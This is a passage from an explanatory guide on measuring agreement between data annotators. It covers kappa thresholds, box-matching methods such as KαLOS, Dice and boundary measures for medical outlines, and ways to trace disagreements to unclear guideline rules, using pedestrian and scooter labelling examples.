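The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the most popular scale in 1977 and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. McHugh's scale is stricter because 0.61 seemed too low to call "substantial" in a clinical laboratory. Applying such labels to AC1 is worse still. When Wongpakaran and colleagues did so, agreement on the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.752).

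Minimum acceptable scores vary as much as the words used to describe agreement. McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* cites a minimum of 0.40 for tests in clinical use. The annotators in the first pedestrian table would meet the 0.40 minimum but not McHugh's 0.60.

No single kappa threshold could work for every task, because kappa depends on how common each class is as well as on the annotators. A threshold of 0.60 would pass the two scooter annotators in one sample and fail them in another. The harm from a disagreement also varies between tasks. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that a score is not directly connected to its clinical usefulness, and that the same agreement may be sufficient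 in one setting but not in another.

A simpler figure, which a safety engineer can judge more easily, is the share of pedestrians considered relevant by one annotator that the other left out. Before the clarification, B left out 30 of the 70 pedestrians whom A considered relevant, or 43%. Afterwards, B left out 5 of 70, or 7%. Whether 7% is tolerable depends on what the car does about people missing from its labels, so a team can set a limit for its own application.

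### Scores by class and condition

An average over classes can hide low agreement on the class that matters. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand relationships between people, reports an overall alpha of 0.81, but one of its six dimensions scored only 0.64. In the breast cancer samples that Zapf and colleagues examined, four experienced pathologists agreed on 96% of cases for one property of the tumour and 10% for another. James encourages researchers to analyse disagreement across classes and subgroups. They can calculate kappa for a single class by treating that class as "yes" and everything else as "no".

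Splitting the results by condition can reveal even more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrian crops show people beside the road, and the rest show people much further away.

| Crops | Both yes | A only | B only | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the road | 36 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Further away | 4 | 8 | 8 | 880 | 0.32 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.54 |

The overall kappa is higher than the kappa in either group. Both annotators know that people beside the road are more likely to be relevant, and this shared knowledge produces most of the overall score. Among the people beside the road, where clear labels matter most, they agree barely more than by chance. For driving data, useful splits include distance, darkness and how much of a person is hidden. Each group needs enough rare cases, so the team has to choose the splits before it draws the sample.

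### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement scores measure consistency, not accuracy, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out in *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026). McHugh, however, reads percent agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so 94% agreement means that at least 6% of the crops have a wrong label from at least one annotator. But the other 94% are correct only if the annotators never both mislabel the same crop.

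Suppose the clarified rule defines "relevant" as "on the road". A and B apply it well and reach a kappa of 0.92. Another 30 crops show people on the pavement who are about to step off the kerb, and both annotators follow the rule and label them "not relevant". These crops count as agreement, so they don't lower the score, even though the braking system needed all 30 to be labelled "relevant".

A team can raise agreement by making a rule worse. The rule "relevant means more than 100 pixels tall" would probably produce a very high kappa, because software can measure height and annotators would have little to judge. It would also exclude most of the people a fast car has to detect in time. James also warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and advises researchers to publish evidence of validity alongside the score, such as ambiguous examples or comparisons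 with an outside reference. For pedestrians, that reference could be the next few seconds of the recording, which will often show who stepped into the road.

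## Measuring agreement on boxes and outlines

Annotators who label a whole street image choose what to box. One may draw seven boxes and another nine, and their files don't record which boxes mark the same person. Somebody has to pair the boxes before calculating kappa or alpha, because both statistics compare labels given to the same item.

One early solution was to compare pixels instead. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) marks each pixel as inside or outside a box and calculates alpha from the results. This avoids pairing boxes but doesn't distinguish one object from another. If one annotator draws separate boxes around two people standing side by side and another draws a single box around both, they agree on almost every pixel, even though one recorded two people and the other recorded one.

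### From boxes to a table of labels

KαLOS, the method that Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst developed, pairs the boxes first and compares the classes afterwards. It has four steps.

The first step is to choose a distance between boxes and a threshold beyond which two boxes cannot count as the same object. The distance is usually 1 − IoU, which is 0 for identical boxes and 1 for boxes that do not overlap. To find the threshold, the researchers collect two sets of distances. The first is measured between boxes that different annotators drew on the same image, many of which mark the same object. The second is measured between boxes from different images, which can overlap only by chance. The threshold is the distance at which a pair is equally likely to come from either set. If several distance measures are available, the researchers pick the one that best separates the two sets.

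Next, the software discards every pair beyond the threshold and repeatedly takes the best remaining pair. A pair of boxes with the same class always takes priority over a pair with different classes, regardless of overlap. This helps when objects share the same space. In one photograph, two annotators each labelled the same animal as both "cow" and "calf", and overlap alone could not determine which boxes to match.

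The software then builds a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each object. If an annotator did not mark an object, the entry is "no object", which counts as disagreement with any class. If the annotator was not assigned that image or class, the entry stays blank and is excluded from alpha. If both cases were left blank, annotators could skip difficult objects without lowering the score.

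Finally, the software calculates alpha for each image and averages the results. An image that everyone leaves empty counts as perfect agreement, which can be misleading for driving data. If 900 of 1,000 frames show an empty road and alpha averages 0.20 in the rest, the overall score is 0.92. Pooling all the objects into one calculation can instead let one crowded square outweigh dozens of streets with a single pedestrian. A team should therefore also report the average for images in which at least one annotator marked something.

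### Two rules for one cyclist

Suppose two annotators label a street image that shows four pedestrians and a cyclist. They agree on the pedestrians, but for the cyclist, the first annotator draws a box around only the rider, 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The second draws a box around the rider and bicycle, 100 wide and 130 high, which contains the first box. The boxes cover 4,000 and 13,000 pixels, so their IoU is 4,000/13,000, or 0.31.

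With a minimum IoU of 0.5, the boxes do not match. The table then has two columns for the cyclist, so each annotator appears to have missed an object that the other found, even though both labelled the cyclist. Alpha for the image is 0.39. With a minimum of 0.25, the boxes match, the annotators agree on the label, and alpha is 1.

The outcome also depends on the first annotator's other choices. The table below adds two variations. In one, the first annotator labels the person "rider", a separate class. In the other, the first annotator labels the person "cyclist" and draws a separate box, 100 pixels wide and 70 high, around the bicycle. This box lies inside the second annotator's box.

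| First annotator's labels | Minimum IoU of 0.5 | Minimum IoU of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| "cyclist" around the rider | two missed objects; alpha 0.39 | full agreement; alpha 1.00 |
| "rider" around the rider | two missed objects; alpha 0.41 | one class disagreement; alpha 0.47 |
| "cyclist" around the rider, "bicycle" around the bicycle | bicycle paired with the other annotator's cyclist, rider missed; alpha 0.41 | cyclists paired, bicycle missed; alpha 0.70 |

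The underlying problem is that the annotators followed different rules about what belongs in the box, and none of these results reveals it. The perfect score is the most dangerous result because one box is more than three times the size of the other, and collision-avoidance software would treat them very differently. A team can find such cases by calculating the score at both thresholds and looking at the pairs that match only at the lower one. A box that lies entirely inside another annotator's box is also a warning sign.

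### Which threshold is right?

Calibration does not settle the cyclist's case. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst calculated thresholds for three datasets that several people had labelled: LVIS, which contains everyday photographs, TexBiG, which contains pages of historical documents, and the chest X-rays of VinDr-CXR. Converted from distances to minimum IoUs, they are:

| Dataset | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
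|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVIS | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| TexBiG | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.13 |

The cyclist's two boxes would narrowly fail to match under the overall LVIS threshold. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the rider's box is medium and the joint box is large by the usual size definitions. The two would match under the threshold for medium boxes but not under the one for large boxes.

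The VinDr-CXR threshold is so low that two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels would match if they shared a corner of 9 by 9 pixels. This may be reasonable for a diffuse patch on an X-ray, but calibration makes the threshold more lenient when annotators place their boxes less precisely. This makes scores at calibrated thresholds a poor way to compare two annotation companies, so a buyer should fix the threshold in advance.

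Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst report full results for three kinds of data and measure the match differently for each. For LIDC-IDRI, the Lung Image Database Consortium's collection, they use the volume the outlines share. For MARS, a set of videos of mice, they use the distance between marked body points.

| Dataset | Minimum similarity | Alpha | Alpha with a looser match | Alpha with a stricter match |
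|---|---|---|---|---|
| TexBiG, document parts | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.94 at 0.10 | 0.35 at 0.90 |
| LIDC-IDRI, lung nodules | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 at 0.20 | 0.33 at 0.60 |
| MARS, mouse poses | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 at 0.82 | −0.07 at 0.98 |

Depending on the threshold, the same mouse labels can show almost perfect agreement or agreement worse than chance, so a score means little without its threshold. MARS needs a strict threshold because mice filmed by a fixed camera in the same cage have similar positions even in unrelated frames.

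For the lung scans, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst take the flat scores between 0.20 and 0.50 as a sign that radiologists agree on where the nodules are and what they are. That can be true only of nodules that more than one radiologist outlined. Accepting looser matches would have raised alpha if the radiologists disagreed mainly about edges, but it did not, so most of the disagreement must be over which nodules to outline at all.

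The consortium's 3-millimetre rule may be partly responsible. One radiologist might measure a nodule at 3.1 millimetres and outline it, while another measures it at 2.9 and marks only its centre. The analysis excludes nodules without outlines, so the second radiologist would appear to have found nothing.

### Testing the method with synthetic errors

Nobody knows the true level of agreement in a real dataset, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst built a program that adds realistic errors to existing labels. They modelled the errors on differences between annotators in LVIS, TexBiG and VinDr-CXR. The program removes, adds, splits and merges objects, changes their classes, and moves or resizes their boxes. It also reproduces some human habits, such as annotators being more likely to disagree about whether small objects exist, and tending to misplace boxes horizontally or vertically instead of diagonally.

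Because the program records which boxes belong together, the researchers could check how well four methods paired them. Almost all the pairs that each method made were correct (about 97% to 100%). The simple method of taking the best remaining pair missed the fewest true pairs, and its results hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the order of the annotators and boxes. The KαLOS score fell steadily as they added errors, as an agreement score should.

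However, the test could not have revealed the cyclist problem. The researchers had measured the real differences between annotators by pairing boxes at a fixed IoU of 0.5, so a cyclist boxed by two people under different rules would have entered the model as one missed object and one invented object.

The score also rose as the number of annotators increased from 2 to 18, even when the error level stayed the same, although the gains were small after six to eight. The researchers present this as a benefit of hiring more annotators, but it is awkward in a measure of consistency because the individual annotators are no more reliable. The "no object" entries are probably the cause. With two annotators, these entries can never match each other, because every column contains at least one box. With six, if one person draws a stray box, the other five all count as agreeing with each other. A team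 should therefore compare KαLOS scores only between jobs with the same number of annotators.

### Counting near misses

A threshold treats two boxes that just miss it the same as two boxes at opposite ends of the street. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no match with a cost that grows as the boxes move apart. Software finds the pairing with the lowest total cost, and each unpaired box incurs a fixed penalty.

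The positional dissimilarity of a pair of boxes is (1 − GIoU)/2. GIoU, or generalised IoU, is the IoU minus the share of the smallest enclosing box that neither box covers, so it still distinguishes nearby boxes from distant ones when they do not overlap. The cyclist's larger box contains the smaller one and is therefore also the enclosing box, so GIoU equals IoU and the dissimilarity is (1 − 0.31)/2, or about 0.35. With a penalty of 0.5, the boxes stay paired and count as a partial disagreement, which describes them better than "missed" or "agreed".

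The penalty still has to be set. Prokhorov and Kalinin used the KαLOS calibration on TexBiG and got 0.222, which would leave the cyclist's boxes unpaired. The score also still drops slightly when two boxes become too far apart to pair. If the four pedestrians match perfectly and the penalty is 0.222, the score is about 0.96 when the cyclist's boxes are just close enough to pair and 0.93 when they are not.

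In one experiment, the researchers shifted the boxes in a set of facial photographs further and further from their original positions. Their measure fell almost every time the shift increased (a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was 0.790 for alpha and the F1 score, which both used an IoU threshold. The shifts were artificial, and the researchers had no expert ratings of how serious each disagreement was.

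The photographs, from a collection called ACNE04, also illustrate a limit of any such score. Two groups of experts drew boxes around the acne in them. The first group drew about 13 boxes per image, and the second, which was instructed to mark more lesions, drew about 27. A graded score can measure this gap precisely, but it can't show that the gap comes from the instructions.

### Outlines in medical images

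Radiologists and radiotherapy teams often trace the shape of an organ or tumour instead of drawing a box around it. The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score, calculated from volumes if the scan is three-dimensional. Boundary measures are based on the distance between the outlines. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray pixel can determine this value, so many researchers use the 95th percentile of these distances, known as HD95.

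The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions. In *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment* (Schmidt, Bajerski and colleagues, 2026), two doctors independently outlined pelvic organs in scans of ten prostate cancer patients.

| Structure | Dice | HD95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.96 | 2.1 mm |
| Right femur | 0.96 | 3.1 mm |
| Prostate | 0.85 | 2.3 mm |
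| Penile bulb | 0.59 | 3.4 mm |

The doctors' outlines were almost as far apart for the femur as for the penile bulb, but the Dice scores suggest excellent agreement on the femur and poor agreement on the penile bulb. Much of the difference in scores is due to the organs' sizes. If one doctor outlines a ball-shaped organ 2 millimetres further out than the other all the way round, Dice is 0.93 when the smaller outline is 80 millimetres across, but 0.64 when it is 14 millimetres across.

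Disagreement measured as a distance is easier for a doctor to judge, because the doctor can decide whether 2 millimetres matters for a given treatment. Distances are less useful when images have different scales, and *IMA++* (2025), a collection of skin-lesion outlines, cautions against comparing boundary distances across images.

A third option is surface Dice, which *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (2018) introduced. It measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a set tolerance of each other. The researchers set the tolerance for each organ at the 95th percentile of the distances between experts' outlines. This is sensible where the scan is blurred, but if the experts differ because they follow different rules about where an organ ends, the tolerance will hide that difference.

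Dice can also combine differences in outlines with missed objects in a single score. For *TriALS* (2026), two radiologists outlined tumours and other lesions in liver scans, and any lesion that only one of them marked scored zero. Their average Dice was 0.742 on scans with contrast dye and 0.574 on scans without it. An average of 0.574 could mean that both found every lesion but drew the edges differently, or that 30% of the lesions were marked by only one radiologist and the rest averaged 0.82. The researchers also calculated how many lesions both radiologists found, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

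If researchers pool all the pixels instead, missing a lesion may barely change the score. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) give an example with three structures in which an outline of only one gets a higher Dice score than outlines of all three. Their examples concern algorithms, but the arithmetic is the same for two annotators. They also show that two very different boundaries can have the same Dice score. Reporting several measures is therefore safer. *Unified-protocol voxel-level pulmonary embolism annotations for three public CT angiography datasets* (2026) does this for blood clots in the lungs, reporting Dice, the average distance between surfaces, the share of the surface within 1 millimetre, and a score for finding each clot.

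### Why large objects hide boundary disagreement

When an object doubles in width and height, its area quadruples but its outline only doubles in length, so the interior, where annotators nearly always agree, accounts for more of the IoU. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fridge and a wing that two LVIS annotators each outlined. The fridge has more than 100 times the wing's area, but the gaps between the outlines look similar at the same magnification. The IoU is 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

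Their alternative, Boundary IoU, counts only the pixels of each shape within a set distance of its own edge. They used a distance of 2% of the image's diagonal. By this measure, the fridge scores 0.87 and the wing still scores 0.81. Two objects are weak evidence, but the researchers also cite an older study in which the gap between two people's outlines seldom exceeded 1% of the diagonal, whatever the object's size.

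Two boxes can have a high IoU and still differ by a distance that is dangerous for a self-driving car. Suppose a 12-metre bus stands side-on and is 600 pixels wide in the image, so each pixel covers 2 centimetres. If one annotator places the rear edge 30 pixels further out than another, the IoU is still 0.95 (600/630), but the boxes differ by 60 centimetres of road, which planning software might treat as free space. Adding the same 30 pixels to a pedestrian's box 25 pixels wide would reduce the IoU to 0.45. For large, close objects, a team should measure the disagreement at each edge and convert it to a distance on the road.

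### The agreement check in MicroVision

Rasch and Pai measured agreement on class and position in the street images of MicroVision. Three annotators independently labelled 258 randomly chosen images, and the researchers averaged the results for the three pairs of annotators. Overall, kappa was 0.82 and the mean IoU was 0.89. In the table, each cell gives kappa followed by mean IoU. "Small" means an area below 96 by 96 pixels, and "large" means at least 288 by 288.

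| Class | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| Cyclist | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| E-scooter rider | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Parked bicycle | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Parked e-scooter | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.87 |
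| All classes | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.89 |

The IoU figures vary much less than the kappas, partly because of how Rasch and Pai paired the boxes. They accepted a pair only if the boxes had the same class and an IoU above 0.5. The mean IoU covers only these pairs, so it could not fall below 0.5. If one annotator had boxed a cyclist without the bicycle, as in the earlier example, the pair would not have counted toward the mean.

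Boxes in an accepted pair cannot disagree about class, so the disagreement measured by kappa must come from unpaired boxes. Rasch and Pai do not explain how they counted these. A low kappa here may mean that annotators missed objects, chose different classes or drew very different boxes. For small pedestrians, it seems likely that annotators missed objects, because the published rules mention no minimum size and each annotator had to decide how far away a person could be and still need a box.

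Some of the scores are probably based on few objects. If the sample resembled the whole dataset, it contained about 127 parked bicycles, of which perhaps ten were large, so the perfect kappa for large parked bicycles is weak evidence of agreement. Scores for small objects are more reliable because these objects make up 67% of the dataset.

Rasch and Pai also do not say whether the annotators drew the boxes on the 258 images from scratch or corrected boxes that a model had proposed, as they did for the dataset as a whole. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst excluded datasets with automatic proposals from their analysis of how annotators place boxes, because proposals obscure the natural variation between people.

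Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 radiotherapy studies in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*. They found that doctors generally agree more when they edit a shared automatic outline than when they draw their own, although the benefit is limited for complex anatomy. In several of the studies, the same doctors outlined the same scans twice within a month, so memory may also have raised their agreement.

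Some of the gain may be real, because a good proposal can help a careless annotator avoid mistakes. But two annotators will also agree if they both leave a wrong edge where the software put it. To find out whether annotators understand the rules, a team should have them label at least part of the sample without proposals.

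## Finding the cause of a disagreement

An agreement score shows how much annotators differ but not whether the cause is the rule, the annotator or the data. Each cause tends to leave a different pattern, so a team can look for the cause by having annotators label some items again, checking where the disputes cluster, and asking annotators which rule they applied. The team can also rewrite the rule and test it on new items.

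| Cause | Same annotator, same item again | Where disputes fall | What annotators say | After a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rule | same answer | one class or condition | cite the same sentence but read it differently | disputes fall |
| Missing rule | usually the same answer | one type of object | cite no rule, or an unsuitable one | disputes fall |
| Slip | corrected answer | scattered | recognise the mistake | no change |
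| Lack of skill | varies | one or a few annotators | cite the right rule but misjudge the object | no change without training |
| Undecidable data | answer wavers | small, dark or hidden objects | cannot tell | no change |

A disagreement can have more than one cause, such as an ambiguous rule and a dark image. The aim is to estimate how many disagreements each cause accounts for, not to classify every one.

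In an invented example, each of 1,000 image crops shows one person on or beside a scooter. Two annotators from a pool of ten label each crop "pedestrian" or "scooter rider". They follow the scooter rule suggested earlier, under which a person with at least one foot on the scooter is a rider. The two labels differ on 100 crops.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

The team mixes the 100 disputed crops into later work, so that each one goes back to the two annotators who disagreed on it. A gap of several weeks makes it less likely that they remember their answers. The team should also repeat some undisputed crops, or annotators may notice that everything they see twice is difficult.

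If the two annotators read a rule differently, both will usually repeat their answers when they label the same crops again. If one of them made a slip, that person will usually correct it. If both were guessing, each has an even chance of changing their answer, so both will repeat their answers on about a quarter of the crops, one will change on about half, and both will change on about a quarter.

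Suppose both annotators repeat their answers on 58 crops, one changes on 36, and both change on 6. Only guessing makes a double change likely, so the 6 double changes suggest about 24 guessed crops. These would include about 12 of the 36 crops where one annotator changed and 6 of the 58 where neither did. The remaining single changes are roughly 24 slips, and the remaining repeated answers are roughly 52 disputes in which the annotators hold to different readings. These estimates are rough because the number of double changes could easily have been 3 or 10.

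Experts also disagree with themselves. In *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, six epilepsy specialists each marked twice where seizures started in the brain, using recordings with different electrode densities. The average kappa was 0.47 between specialists and 0.56 between two readings by the same specialist. If people differ from themselves almost as much as from their colleagues, a clearer rule can remove only part of the disagreement. However, some of the specialists' changes may have been justified because the recordings differed, so they would probably have agreed with themselves more on identical recordings.

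Like agreement between annotators, self-agreement does not prove accuracy.

### Where the disputes cluster

The team next groups the disputes by class, condition and annotator, and compares each group's share of the disputes with its share of the crops. If night scenes make up 15% of both, darkness is probably not the cause.

Of the 58 crops in the invented batch on which both annotators repeated their answers, 26 show mobility scooters (seated vehicles for people who have difficulty walking), although the whole batch contains only 40 mobility scooters. Another 22 of the 58 show someone with one foot on the ground and the other hidden, and the last 10 have nothing obvious in common. Of the 36 crops on which one annotator changed their answer, 14 involve the same new recruit, who probably needs more training.

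*Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* (Ulvin, Nilsen and colleagues, 2024) tested written criteria for recognising prolonged seizures without convulsions in brain recordings. Two experienced neurophysiologists scored 469 recordings and disagreed on 107, with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers traced each disagreement to a criterion. One-third concerned whether slow brain activity was rhythmic, and 29% concerned whether a pattern fluctuated. Typically, one reader saw fluctuating rhythmic activity, which counts as a possible seizure, and the other saw irregular activity, which does not. The two had already discussed their differences on the first 50 recordings with a third specialist, but that had not settled what "rhythmic" meant.

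The pair of labels in dispute is another clue. In *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome*, three specialists classified 1,350 events in brain recordings. In most of the mismatches, one specialist had labelled the event as nothing. The researchers suggest that the specialists tolerated different amounts of deviation from a typical waveform. If a team labelling driving data finds the same pattern, where one annotator boxes objects that another leaves out, it should check whether the guideline lacks a threshold for when to box an object.

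### Asking which rule they applied

Annotators should explain their answers before they learn that anyone disagreed, and point to the guideline sentence they used. People can invent a justification afterwards, so their explanations can suggest the cause of a disagreement but can't prove it.

In the invented batch, both annotators cite the words "If you cannot see the feet" to explain their labels for the crops with one hidden foot. One takes the words to mean that at least one foot is hidden, sees a hand on the handlebar and chooses "scooter rider". The other takes them to mean that both feet are hidden, sees a foot on the ground and chooses "pedestrian". The rule is therefore ambiguous. For the mobility scooters, one annotator cites the sentence about a foot on the scooter, while the other cites no rule and says that a mobility scooter is like a wheelchair. Nobody had decided how to label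 people on mobility scooters, so a rule is missing.

Researchers can locate the source of a disagreement without interviewing annotators by splitting a question into parts. Penquitt and colleagues replaced "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two questions, one about whether the object was a real human and one about what the person was doing. If annotators disagree on the first, the object may be a statue or a poster, and if they disagree on the second, the guideline may be unclear about riders. The researchers collected more answers where opinions differed widely.

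Splitting the question also seemed to improve the labels. Correcting the dataset with the single question introduced several hundred new errors, while the more thorough methods introduced far fewer. But the comparison favours the split version, because it used twice as many answers and the researchers counted errors against reference labels that came from the split questions.

Even a few disagreements can have several causes. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), clinicians annotated 11 cancer patients' records twice and disagreed on four. One disagreement disappeared when the researchers told the clinicians to rely only on the record and assume nothing about the patient's history. Another came from a clinician's mistake about the cancer's stage. The other two concerned whether the patient's history complied with treatment guidelines, and the researchers excluded those records. Excluding disputed records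 makes a benchmark more consistent, but in a safety-critical test it can remove the cases that most need checking.

### Testing the new rule on fresh items

Someone who knows the application now has to decide what the rule should be. In the invented case, a safety engineer decides that people on mobility scooters count as pedestrians because they move at close to walking pace. The guideline's author adds that rule and rewrites the other rule as "If no foot is visible on the scooter and at least one foot is hidden".

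To test the new rule, the team draws another 1,000 crops in the same way and recruits 20 new annotators. It randomly assigns half of the annotators to the old rule and half to the new one, and each group labels every crop twice. Relabelling the original 100 crops would be a poor test because the original annotators have already thought about them and the author wrote the new rule to fit them.

| Disputed crops (invented) | Old rule | New rule |
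|---|---|---|
| Mobility scooters | 25 | 2 |
| One foot on the ground, one hidden | 21 | 15 |
| Everything else | 51 | 50 |
| Total | 97 | 67 |

The missing rule caused nearly all the disputes over mobility scooters. The rewording for hidden feet helped little, if at all, since a drop from 21 to 15 could be due to chance. When the team asks again, annotators agree on what the new sentence means but not on whether a blur beside the wheel is a foot. Those crops need an expert's judgement or a label that records the doubt. If the annotators had still read the sentence in two ways, the author would have needed to try another version before concluding that the images were the cause.

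As in a pilot, the annotators should be new, so they cannot rely on a team's unwritten rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a codebook for political statements whose original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

Testing a new rule on fresh items matters because a rule that fixes the cases its author studied may do little for other cases. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, language models labelled diseases and other terms in biomedical abstracts, and a model rewrote the guidelines after comparing the results with reference labels. In ten abstracts about diseases, one new rule cut a common type of omission from seven cases to one. Across three datasets, each with 100 separate abstracts, the rewritten guidelines raised the F1 score by only 0.01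 to 0.03. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases found. The rewriting also introduced some false positives.

A team can also conclude too quickly that the remaining disagreement is genuine. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguities and missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, and the researchers argue from this that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disputes. This is weak evidence, because a guideline sentence with two readings would split five people three to two or four to one, and would never produce five different labels.

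### Using language models to find gaps

Language models can apply a draft guideline to thousands of items before a team hires any annotators. If several models disagree about an item, the rule may be unclear. Three 2026 papers tested this idea on text.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of online mathematics lessons, with each of a tutor's remarks to be assigned to one of 29 teaching moves or to none. Six models from different companies applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks. Two education experts then gave feedback based on the models' disagreements, in three ways, and a model used the feedback to revise the codebook. As a test, the six models used each version to label 4,032 other remarks for which the experts had agreed on labels.

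| Codebook | Accuracy on held-out remarks |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| A model revises it alone | 53.1% |
| Experts check and edit a model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions about the disputes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% |

The model's failure to improve the codebook on its own makes sense, because a disagreement can reveal a gap without showing how to fill it. The best method needed only 120 labelled remarks and about three hours from each expert. The experts estimated that they had spent about 300 hours on the original project, but this comparison overstates the time saved. They had already finished that six-month project, so they knew the task thoroughly, and they had labelled the held-out remarks during it. The result does not show that three hours would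 be enough for experts new to a project.

He and colleagues scored each dispute among six models from 0, when all six agreed, to 1, when all six differed. A rule with two readings would produce an even split between two labels, which scores only 0.39. A team looking for ambiguous rules should therefore check even splits as well as the highest scores.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested whether texts that divide people also divide models. Its three authors and 13 models each answered a yes-or-no question about 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the authors agreed more, two randomly chosen models gave different answers 7.5% of the time on texts the authors labelled unanimously and 25% of the time on texts that divided the authors. The other seven studies showed a similar gap. A group of 165 crowd workers, who labelled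 20 texts per study, also disagreed more on texts that divided the authors or the models.

The researchers rewrote the codebook for one task, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three of them rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, but they were relabelling the same 100 texts with a codebook they had written, so this was not a held-out test. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, which is somewhat better evidence because practice can't explain it. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

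Tai and Li started from a model's errors instead of disagreements between models. They compared the model's answers with reference labels, found the classes it confused most, and read five to ten affected texts for each pattern of confusion. They then decided whether the cause was the model, the codebook's wording, the reference label, or a decision that the codebook's definitions could not settle. They revised the codebook only if the same faulty clause explained most of the cases.

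One codebook sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Its "other" class was defined mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. After Tai and Li clarified both entries, the F1 score for "other" on 1,045 held-out reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not changed that entry. They left another low-scoring class alone because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so it made no sense to reword the rule to match them.

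The other codebook classified statements about European Union summits. It gave conflicting advice on sentences with "must" or "should", and resolving the conflict raised one model's average F1 on 321 held-out statements from 0.65 to 0.68. The gains did not carry over to a second model, and a further revision designed for that model lowered the first model's average by 0.035. Tai and Li did not test the revisions on human annotators, and a team cannot assume that a rewrite will help people if it can help one model and harm another.

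All three papers concern text, mostly in social research. Models may also make the same mistake because they learn from much of the same writing. For example, they could all give "scooter" its everyday meaning and miss the one a safety engineer intends. Using models from different companies, as He and colleagues did, reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

In the nearest test in medicine, which also used text, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (*Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, 2026) had a model relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 findings and compared the results with a public dataset's existing labels. Kappa was 0.88 overall but only 0.31 for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Some reports with a positive label mentioned only small nodes. Radiologists reviewed 100 of these disagreements and supported the model's label in 91, the existing label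 in 8 and both in one. Because they found both labels defensible in only one case, the cause looks more like a missing rule that is obvious to radiologists than reports that are impossible to decide. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that explicit criteria might help, but they did not test any.

Disagreements between models can also be false. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), two models extracted information from 400 reports so that clinicians could review the cases where the models disagreed. The models appeared to disagree on 96.8% of final diagnoses, partly because the comparison software counted different wordings of the same diagnosis as disagreements.

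Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on driving images.

### A radiologist re-reads suspect X-rays

Models can also flag images whose labels they cannot learn. Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, applied this method to 5,856 children's chest X-rays that doctors had labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They trained several models on different parts of the collection and flagged about 200 images that the models could not classify consistently. The method classed these images as unclear and identified none as mislabelled.

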